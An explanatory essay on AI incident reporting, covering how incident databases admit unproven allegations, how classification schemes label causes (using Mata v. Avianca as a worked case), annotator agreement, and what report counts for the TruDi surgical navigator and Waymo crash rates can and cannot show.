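Suppose a reader sends the AIID a local news story about the crash with the late camera network. The headline is "Self-driving car hits pedestrian", and the article says only that the car's driver assistance was on.

The editor first files the story as a report, entering its link, title, author, dates and full text. The editor may remove adverts and menus but must not rewrite the article, so the misleading headline stays. The editor then searches the database for the crash, using the company's name, the location and distinctive phrases. If the crash is already there, the editor adds the story as another report on the existing incident.

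If the crash is new, the editor asks five questions. Is there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help to produce the event? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate? The editor can answer most of these from the article, but the article establishes only that the system was involved. Nobody outside the company knows yet that the network was 0.8 seconds late, so the editor has to answer the third question by judging what probably happened.

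The editor then writes the incident record. A suitable title would be "Car Reportedly Using Driver Assistance Struck Pedestrian", plus a place name. Under the guide, editors should not treat marketing labels as technical conclusions, so the title leaves out "self-driving". A description of about 500 characters covers the event, the role of AI and the harm. Separate fields list the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems implicated. No field in the guide's list records which part of the system failed, although other researchers may later add labels for the cause.

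If an investigator publishes the logs a year later, the editors attach that document to the same incident, and should revise the description when it changes the essential account of what the AI did. If the logs showed that the driver had overridden the software, as the NTSB found in the Katy crash, the editors might have to reclassify the record or remove it.

The AI Incident Database did not create its record of the Miami robot until 4 April 2026, eleven weeks after the collision. The record also lists the robot among the system's developers and deployers. According to the guide, editors should correct this kind of mistake, because products belong in the field for systems.

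### What the editors have learned

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents for a paper presented in 2025 and found that some facts will remain unknown no matter how thoroughly an editor investigates. News stories seldom describe the technology in detail, and even the developer may not know how a customer had configured it. Logs may not cover the relevant moment, or may be destroyed. They therefore expect gaps even if reporting becomes mandatory. AI's causal role is one of the facts they say may be impossible to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI.

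The AI Incident Database (AIID) paper *Defining an “AI Incident”* argues that databases should record uncertain events, as aviation and cybersecurity databases do. The comparison with aviation is a little generous, because the paper describes the US aviation database as combining flight logs with expert investigations, and the AIID seldom has either. The paper also acknowledges that the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty. The 2026 guide partly addresses it with rules on cautious wording and notes about disputed facts.

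Deciding which events make up one incident is also difficult. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count this as one incident or as one per family, and it isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended.

The AIID groups repeated failures as "variants", which are distinct events with the same system and similar causes and harms. Editors need to know the causes to group events this way. One AIID record concerns a Tesla that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel, and another a Tesla whose Autopilot mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light. Those are easy to tell apart, but Paeth and colleagues note that crash reports about the same vehicle often contain no distinguishing technical details. Under the current guide, editors should usually link such events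 as "related" if they don't know the system or if the mechanisms differ. This is sensible because a related link doesn't imply a shared cause.

The AIID accepts events with no clear victim as possible harms to society. One record concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues aren't sure that any individual viewer was harmed, and they describe such cases as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

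When someone disputes AI's role, the guide tells editors to attribute the claim to its source and explain the uncertainty. If later reporting undermines the original story, for example by showing that a forensic report on a supposed deepfake was forged, editors should revise the record or stop work on it. They may have to remove it if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on editors, because an accused company would otherwise have to prove that AI was absent.

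### Screening the news with language models

AIM starts with a commercial service, Event Registry, that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day carry an AI-related tag. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and AIM gives the event the most common classification. For example, if two out of three articles describe a hazard, AIM classifies the event as a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, writes the summary and labels, then checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

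The pipeline's main benefit is scale, since a small team of volunteers couldn't read 1,000 events a day. It is also fast, and normally handles events that are one to four days old. But the vote among articles gives little protection if all the outlets repeated the same mistaken police statement. AIM writes its summary when it adds the event, and collects further articles for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Investigators usually take much longer than four days, so their findings may never reach the original entry.

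The entry for a death on the Shanghai metro uses the same reasoning as the Miami case. A platform door trapped a passenger, and a driverless train struck her. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes the death to the AI system's "use and malfunction", although it also mentions a manual override of the safety controls and a late emergency stop. If staff overrode the controls, the system may have followed their commands. The entry is also tagged "Democracy & human autonomy", for no clear reason.

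Two doubtful entries can't establish an error rate, and OECD's methodology page doesn't give one. The best measurements come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten AIID incidents under five schemes. The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on answers, which served as the benchmark for the models.

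The experts often disagreed at first. On a version of the kappa scale, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models scored below zero on risk level, so they matched the agreed answers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on all five schemes. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when they repeated the task, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

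These results are encouraging, but the comparison favored the models. The researchers revised the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents, though they plan to keep some incidents aside in future. The human baseline is also low because it compares the experts' answers with each other from before their discussion. Each expert would probably have scored higher against the agreed answers, which they had helped to write.

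Human editors had already accepted all ten incidents in the pilot, so it can't show how often a model would wrongly admit a story about failed brakes or reject a real AI failure. Testing that would require a set of news stories that includes ones the editors rejected.

### Whether to admit unproven allegations

The main argument for admitting allegations is that if a database waited for confirmation, the company involved could keep an accident out by saying nothing. The company usually holds the logs, and McGregor points out that safety data can also become evidence in a product liability case. An early record can also help people notice a pattern before anyone has proved the cause, and editors can add better evidence when it arrives.

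But a false allegation can do damage long before anyone corrects it, if anyone does. Readers may blame a company for something its software didn't do, and engineers looking for examples of model failure may instead find a crash that happened because a train's brakes were off. Totals can also hide the difference between proven and unproven cases. News coverage makes this worse, because a driverless train hitting a wall is a better story than an ordinary train hitting one.

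The case for admitting doubtful events seems stronger, because editors can correct a record later, but nobody has a reason to investigate an event that was never recorded. Users still need a way to separate allegations from findings. The AIID labels developers, deployers and harmed parties "alleged" in every record, whether the evidence is a court ruling or a bystander's video, so the label doesn't show which claims are findings. Editors can add "reportedly" to a title, but that is hard to filter by.

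One scheme researchers use to label incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) already marks technical causes as "known" or "potential". A similar field for AI's role could distinguish an allegation from a company's admission or an investigator's finding. For the Miami robot, this field would show that the only public explanation of the failure came from Coco.

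## Why do classification schemes disagree about the cause of the same incident?

After editors accept an incident into a database, other researchers may label its cause. Their labels often differ because some classification schemes cover why a model gave a wrong answer, while others cover how its use led to harm. The schemes also differ in how many causes they allow per incident, and news reports seldom contain enough evidence to determine the cause.

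### Four ways to label a cause

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents the most technical scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), designed for the AI Incident Database. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, then the methods behind it, such as a neural network, and finally the technical failures that could explain what went wrong. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure of the AI system, and a potential failure as one that "probably" did. Because both definitions concern the system's failure, a GMF label suggests why the system failed but does not establish whether that failure contributed to the harm.

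*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown's CSET, sorts incidents by how the AI system led to the harm. Three of the six routes are intentional: a developer builds a system to do harm, a user misuses a system meant for something else, or an attacker interferes with a system. The other three are unintentional. "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions and bias. In a "failure of human oversight", the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes. "Integration harm" happens when a system works as intended but does damage because of where somebody deployed it. An incident can involve several of these.

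The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the entity is whichever is "presented as the main cause", so each incident gets only one. The timing field separates few incidents, because 958 of the 988 with published labels are marked post-deployment.

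*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", meaning the ways a system, its makers or users, or the social structures around it bring about risk or harm. The modes fall into four groups, for problems with design, with development and evaluation, with release, and with use. The researchers assigned each of 499 generative AI incidents every mode that fitted. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, while hallucination (a model presenting false claims as fact) had 56.

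### One court case under four schemes

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it invented several court decisions.

The judge's ruling, Castel (2023), *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes what happened next. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the decisions it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, Schwartz put together excerpts of the fake decisions and LoDuca filed them. The two lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May.

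The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 541*. It has published only the MIT labels for the case, which a machine assigned. The GMF and CSET answers below are illustrations based on the schemes' definitions and the judge's findings. The failure modes in the last row are those Li and colleagues assigned to incidents in which someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court.

| Scheme | Field | Answer |
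|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal | Chatbot (known) |
| GMF | Method | Transformer, a type of neural network (known) |
| GMF | Technical failure | Misinformation generation hazard (known), limited dataset (potential) |
| CSET | Mechanism | AI failure, failure of human oversight |
| MIT | Entity | AI |
| MIT | Intent | Unintentional |
| MIT | Timing | Post-deployment |
| Li and colleagues | Failure mode | Hallucination, improper use |

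The schemes differ most clearly in how they treat the lawyers. GMF has no field for them, so it can describe the model in detail without recording that nobody checked the model's output. The CSET mechanisms and the failure modes cover both the model and the lawyers. The MIT label names only the AI, although the taxonomy's definitions fit either answer. They list "generating harmful content" as an example of a risk from AI and "improper use of AI systems" as one from humans. ChatGPT's fabrication and the lawyers' failure to check it both pass the but-for test, but the field allows only one cause.

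The judge held the lawyers and their firm responsible. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. He was deciding whether to punish the lawyers and had no reason to assess OpenAI's part, so his ruling contradicts the MIT label less directly than it seems to.

How an annotator classifies intent depends on when they consider the incident to have ended. Schwartz testified that he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make up cases, so "unintentional" fairly describes the first filing. But the judge found that both lawyers later acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted early on what they had done. An annotator who includes the events of April and May could reasonably choose "intentional".

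Timing raises a similar problem. The false citations appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the model tended to invent things before then. Someone looking for the origin of the flaw would choose "pre-deployment".

Even the CSET label "AI failure" is open to dispute. An invented court case is an error if ChatGPT is supposed to supply facts. But if it is supposed to produce plausible text, it worked as intended, and the mistake was using it for legal research, which would make this an integration harm. An annotator has to decide what the system's specification was, and a news story is unlikely to include that information.

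The cause that a scheme identifies can also depend on whom it counts as harmed. The database lists Mata and the two lawyers as the harmed parties, which makes ChatGPT seem like the natural cause. The judge also counted the time and money that Avianca, the opposing side, wasted on exposing the fake cases. For that harm, the lawyers are a more obvious cause than the chatbot.

### Whether to label the component or its use

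The best argument for technical categories is that engineers can act on them. A team building a translation system can look up past translation incidents, see which failures recur and test for them before release. The AI Incident Database has a "Risk Checklists" feature for this purpose, based on GMF labels according to Paeth and colleagues. "Governance failure" may be an accurate label for the same incidents, but the team couldn't learn from it what to change in the training data.

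Those who favour sociotechnical categories reply that a component label can hide the decisions that did the most damage. Hoffmann gives the example of a voice recognition system that ETS, a testing organisation, used to catch people taking English tests on behalf of visa applicants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS invalidated a test, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged ones, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. "Generalisation failure" might correctly describe the software, but it wouldn't show that the reviewers kept invalidating tests even though almost every recording was flagged.

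Incentives can also matter more than the quality of the output. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require prescribers to consult the tool, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors afraid of losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that patients who need the drugs have trouble getting them. An annotator who looked only for a fault in the model would miss this pressure on doctors.

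A technical scheme is also of little use when nothing malfunctioned. Paeth and colleagues accept that annotators need not apply GMF to incidents such as malicious deepfakes, where the software did what its user wanted. This gap is large because Li and colleagues found malicious use in 40% of the incidents they studied.

Defenders of technical labels have a good reply. A sufficiently alert person could have prevented most accidents, so "oversight failure" fits nearly all of them and can become an excuse for a bad product. Better reviewers at ETS would have limited the damage, but software that flags 97% of recordings would still have been useless. Hoffmann's answer is that some AI failures are probably inevitable even with strict rules, so organisations need ways for people to challenge decisions. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people made mistakes in more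 than 19% of cases because of errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The code needed fixing, but it took a legal challenge to find out. (Hoffmann files this case under "AI failure" without saying whether the algorithm was trained or hand-written, so even that label doesn't establish that a learned component was at fault.)

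The two kinds of label are compatible unless a scheme allows only one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, assigns each incident one primary failure mode. This is supposed to be the one most directly implicated in the harm. In one case, a weapons detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The paper gives the primary failure mode as "general robustness and reliability failure" and mentions only as a contributing factor that no human had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Yet it also calls the model's error "ordinary" and attributes the severity to the escalation procedure. The paper's own rule seems to favour the missing check as the primary failure mode, because it came later in the chain of events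 than the model's error.

The researchers' main reported result is that harm to children occurs most often alongside misuse and failures of deployment and governance, not model defects. If a coder could reasonably have put many of the incidents in either group, the totals partly reflect how the researchers chose between them, and the result is weaker evidence about what caused the harm.

### One standard scheme or several

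*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common scheme, on the grounds that differing definitions and missing details make systematic analysis difficult. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues separate schemes that classify why an incident happened, such as GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy, from those that classify the harm it did. After comparing the existing schemes, they conclude, by contrast, that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions, though conflicting definitions of "incident" need reconciling because they determine who has legal duties.

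Sidhu and colleagues have the stronger argument. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a single scheme would have to leave out either the technical detail or the lawyers' role, or combine several schemes under one name. But readers can compare labels only if annotators have applied more than one scheme to the same incident, and none of the schemes covers the whole AI Incident Database. When Paeth and colleagues counted, 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels and 214 had labels from CSET's separate taxonomy of harms.

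Schemes can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding categories solves this but makes it harder to compare new records with old ones. The MIT taxonomy has another difficulty because it was designed to classify risks, not events that have already happened, which is probably why its definitions refer to how a risk "is presented".

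Differences between studies are hard to interpret when the studies don't share labels. Li and colleagues found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, and that malicious use was common. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite on both points. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI, which is plausible given how many of their incidents involve deepfakes. But the earlier researchers also used different categories and had language models assign them, so some of the difference may come from the method.

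### How often annotators agree

Two people using the same scheme can also disagree. Simple percentages exaggerate how well they agree, because they would sometimes choose the same label by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 incidents into "technical" and "use-related". Each calls 70 of them technical, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

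Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 of their incidents before the coders discussed their differences. They used Krippendorff's alpha for categories of harm and failure modes. This statistic compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

| What the coders labelled | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Alpha | 0.67 |
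| Whether to flag a plausible worst case, when the actual harm was unclear | Kappa | 0.58 |

An alpha of 0.67 means the coders disagreed roughly a third as often as they would have by chance. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. The score for failure modes is at the bottom of that range, so Jiao and colleagues call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional. The coders agreed slightly more about what the harm was than about what had gone wrong, though the gap is small for a sample of 150.

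They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the lawyers filed invented cases without checking them, which looks like improper use, but they also handed over excerpts after the court had asked for the full decisions, which is harder to excuse.

Engineers did better in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which sorted 156 failures of live AI services by root cause. When the researchers labelled 31 of the incidents a second time, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1). Better access to evidence may have helped, but the task was also easier. The engineers chose from only four categories, such as infrastructure failure and operational failure, and had to explain why a service broke down rather than why a model gave a wrong answer.

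Other schemes give less information about agreement between annotators. Li and colleagues had two people code the incidents and settle every disagreement by discussion, but they don't report how often the two disagreed. Paeth and colleagues say that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators using CSET's taxonomy of harms but did not remove it, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences.

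### What outsiders can know

A more basic objection to technical labels is that nobody can diagnose a model's failure from news reports. Pittaras and McGregor agree that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, but they argue that experts can still make useful inferences if they show their evidence and mark their uncertainty.

The method's worked example is a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. The annotator takes the system's goal, translation, directly from the news reports. One report mentions that Facebook had recently announced a move to neural machine translation, which supports the label "neural network". The annotator then looks up other translation incidents in the database, including one about gender bias in Google Translate, and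 consults experts on the known weaknesses of such systems. From this research, the annotator identifies two technical failures, "limited training data" and "distributional bias". A passage about the difficulty of translating Arabic's many dialects provides some support for these labels.

These are sensible guesses, but the reports don't establish what was in Facebook's training data. The method also risks circularity, because annotators who consult earlier labels may use a guess about one translation system to justify the same guess about the next. A count of these labels could eventually look like independent evidence that limited data causes translation errors.

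The "known" and "potential" markers are a partial safeguard if readers pay attention to them. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of labels were only potential, and annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident. Anyone looking for evidence about causes should at least count the two kinds of label separately and treat the potential labels as hypotheses for an investigator to test.

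The objection is much weaker for component error than for its causes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court could establish that ChatGPT's output was wrong without OpenAI's logs, because the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued one of the decisions confirmed that it was fake. But nobody in the courtroom could have explained why the model invented that case. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) makes a similar distinction between an incident's observable features and its underlying causes. It suggests that to find the causes, investigators may need the system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data or the model's weights, and a record of any retraining.

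Sociotechnical labels have the same problem, because outsiders can't see a company's decisions any better than its models. Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on 200 randomly chosen incidents and linked 89 to AI failure. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Intent was often unclear too, and in borderline cases Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Hoffmann's conclusion that most incidents are unintentional therefore depends partly on that assumption. MIT's tracker, by contrast, classifies about half of the incidents in the same database as intentional.

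## What can counts of reports show when many failures go unreported?

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Before then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports, describing injuries to at least ten people, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). These counts can't establish whether adding machine learning caused the rise, because they don't include the number of operations or the number of unreported problems. A headline on the technology site Tom's Hardware presented the rise as the result of adding AI, which may be true.

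### The TruDi lawsuits

Two of the injured patients had strokes and sued. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, was injured as a result. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation with the same surgeon in May 2023, and her suit also describes a damaged carotid artery and a stroke.

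Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company went ahead although Dean had warned it of unresolved problems. She also alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Dean also has an interest, since Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024.

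Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra is right, but the reports also can't show that the AI was harmless.

Ralph tried to find out who or what was at fault before she sued. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), an appeals court opinion, lists the three possibilities she wanted to investigate: the surgeon's negligence, a failure by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly its AI. She already had an affidavit from Dean. Her lawyer said the monitoring company's representative had indicated that its equipment seemed to be working properly.

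A trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents, but the appeals court reversed the order in June 2024 because Ralph had not shown why she needed the evidence before filing a lawsuit. The ruling was procedural and did not address what caused the stroke. In practice, she had to sue the manufacturer before she could get the evidence to judge whether a lawsuit was justified.

Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its report. In the same month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). That suit is probably Fernihough's, which is in the same court.

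### How many operations were there?

To turn a count of reports into a rate for TruDi, one has to divide it by the number of operations that used the device. Suppose surgeons used it in 5,000 operations a year before Acclarent added machine learning. Eight reports in three years, or 15,000 operations, is a rate of 0.53 per 1,000. The table shows the rates that 100 reports over the next four years would give for different numbers of operations, which are also invented.

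| Operations a year after the change | Total in four years | Reports per 1,000 operations | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 5.0 | 9.4 times as high |
| 15,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 | 3.1 times as high |
| 47,000 | 188,000 | 0.53 | The same |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.25 | About half |

The last column depends only on how much use grew, so it would be the same whether surgeons started from 500 operations a year or 50,000. Use of a fairly new device could easily triple in a few years, but it would have to grow more than ninefold to explain the whole rise.

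A smaller increase in use would be enough to explain the rise in reports if hospitals also became more likely to report problems. If use and the likelihood of reporting both tripled, reports would rise ninefold even though each operation was as safe as before.

Chance is a poor explanation for the increase in reports. The FDA received eight reports in the earlier three-year period, which would be plausible if the true average were between about 3.5 and 16, but later reports arrived at a rate of 75 per three years. This comparison assumes that reports arrive independently, which would be false if a company sent in a batch of old complaints. The rise in injuries from one to at least ten is harder to interpret, because one injury is too few to reliably estimate how often TruDi injured people before.

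### Other explanations for the rise

TruDi's instruments had faults that may not have involved the machine learning component. Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments whose calibration made the system display the tip incorrectly (Consumer Recalls USA, *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS070Z, 70 Degree Tip Angle*). That recall apparently dates from 2020, before the company added machine learning. In November 2021, weeks after Acclarent publicised the AI features, it recalled 1,543 more suction instruments for incorrect calibration (RecallCheck, *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments*, 2021). Integra recalled another 265 in July 2024 (RegDataLab, *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing*, 2024). In October 2025, Integra recalled 1,198 adapters that could make the system inaccurate when hospitals used them with certain versions of another part (RegDataLab, *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing*,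 2025).

Any of these faults could lead a surgeon to report that TruDi had shown an instrument in the wrong place. FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) warned surgeons about accuracy errors in this type of device four years before Acclarent's announcement.

One recall does involve software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a version of the program that displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. The agency gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences, and Reuters found injuries of both kinds. But a software change isn't necessarily a change to a trained model, and the record doesn't show which code was involved.

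What the learned component does also matters. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* names two new features, TruSeg and TruPath. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were, and locating instruments is a different task. If that description of the software is complete, a trained model may not have contributed to many of these errors. It could still have contributed to others, for example by mislabelling an artery the surgeon was trying to avoid.

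The number of reports can also rise for administrative reasons. In its 2023 recall letter, Acclarent asked customers to report any problems by phone, and a hospital that gets such a request may report something it would otherwise have ignored. Several people can report the same event. Acclarent also changed owners in 2024, and a new owner may handle complaints differently.

The rise was still a good reason to investigate. An investigator would want to compare operations from the same period with and without the new software, so that publicity and recalls affected both groups. For each injury, it would also help to know whether the surgeon relied on an instrument's position, a label on the anatomy or a suggested path.

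### Why one wrong prediction proves little

If Fernihough is right about the 80% target, a feature that gave a wrong answer one time in five could have met Acclarent's goal. So a single wrong answer would not show that the feature had malfunctioned, although it could still hurt someone.

The problem is worse for models that give probabilities. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease the patient turns out not to have. Even if the device's probabilities are accurate, about one in five patients given an 80% chance will not have the disease.

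Suppose the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, but only 30 have it. If the predictions were right, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move that number by more than eight in either direction. A result of 30 is far outside that range, so the model is miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs.

Far fewer than 100 patients can show this. If ten patients each had an 80% chance of being ill, the probability that three or fewer were ill would be under one in 1,000. Even one healthy patient is slight evidence against the 80% figure, though far too little to call the device defective. A healthy patient is 3.5 times as likely if the true risk is 30% as if it is 80% (0.7 against 0.2).

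A database of adverse events can't show how often a device's predictions are wrong, because people report the predictions that went wrong and not the ones that went right. Suppose it contains 20 reports of healthy patients to whom the device gave an 80% chance of disease. If the device made that prediction for 100 patients, a well-calibrated model should produce about 20 such cases. If it made the prediction for only 25 patients, the same 20 reports would mean the model is badly calibrated, because only about 5 of those patients should have been healthy.

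In practice, the 20 reports might never be filed. A doctor who orders a further test and finds nothing wrong has little reason to think the device malfunctioned, and the result for each of the 70 healthy patients in Babic's example would look like an ordinary false alarm.

Miscalibration also doesn't identify the component at fault. Babic and colleagues describe models that get worse because the patients differ from those in the training data, or because the relationship between symptoms and disease has changed. A hospital could cause the first problem by using a triage tool in intensive care that its developer had tested on general patients. Ordinary code could cause the same miscalibration by sending the model a blood test result in the wrong units.

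Some models output labels rather than probabilities, though. In one report to the FDA, somebody complained that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures". Labelling a leg as an arm would be an error whatever the model's overall accuracy, so one image could be enough to prove it. Samsung Medison, whose subsidiary makes the software, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

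### What Waymo's crash rates show

Waymo publishes the denominator that is missing for TruDi. Its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
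|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The Waymo figures come from its reports under the federal order, and the human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes a large difference because the human injury rate it uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles.

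It also adjusts for injury crashes that are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up about 32% of the total, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to roughly 74%. The air bag comparison also gives 82% without such an adjustment, so Waymo's result doesn't depend on the correction.

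The exact numbers warrant caution. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit its cities, and that the estimate's margin of error is hard to calculate. Its benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts object that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Rates for the rarest crashes are the least certain, because a rate of 0.01 per million miles represents only about three serious crashes, and a few more would change it a lot.

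Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that human drivers' safety is far too low a standard for robotaxis. The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. A robotaxi that beats this rate benefits the public, but it could still cause crashes that a competent driver would avoid.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to be police-reportable in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

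In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller in San Francisco than in the other two larger samples, but in Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog also suggests that inconsistency about which crashes count as police-reportable may have affected the IIHS figure. If police record few minor crashes by human drivers in a city, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

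IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the institute considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

These rates compare the whole automated car, including its maps, brakes and hand-written rules, with people driving ordinary cars, so they can't isolate the effect of the trained networks. But rates for particular types of crash can test a suspicion about the software. If robotaxis often braked for shadows, for example, we would expect other drivers to rear-end them unusually often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that IIHS found automated cars were rear-ended at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were. That makes frequent false braking less likely, although it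 doesn't rule out a software fault in any one crash.

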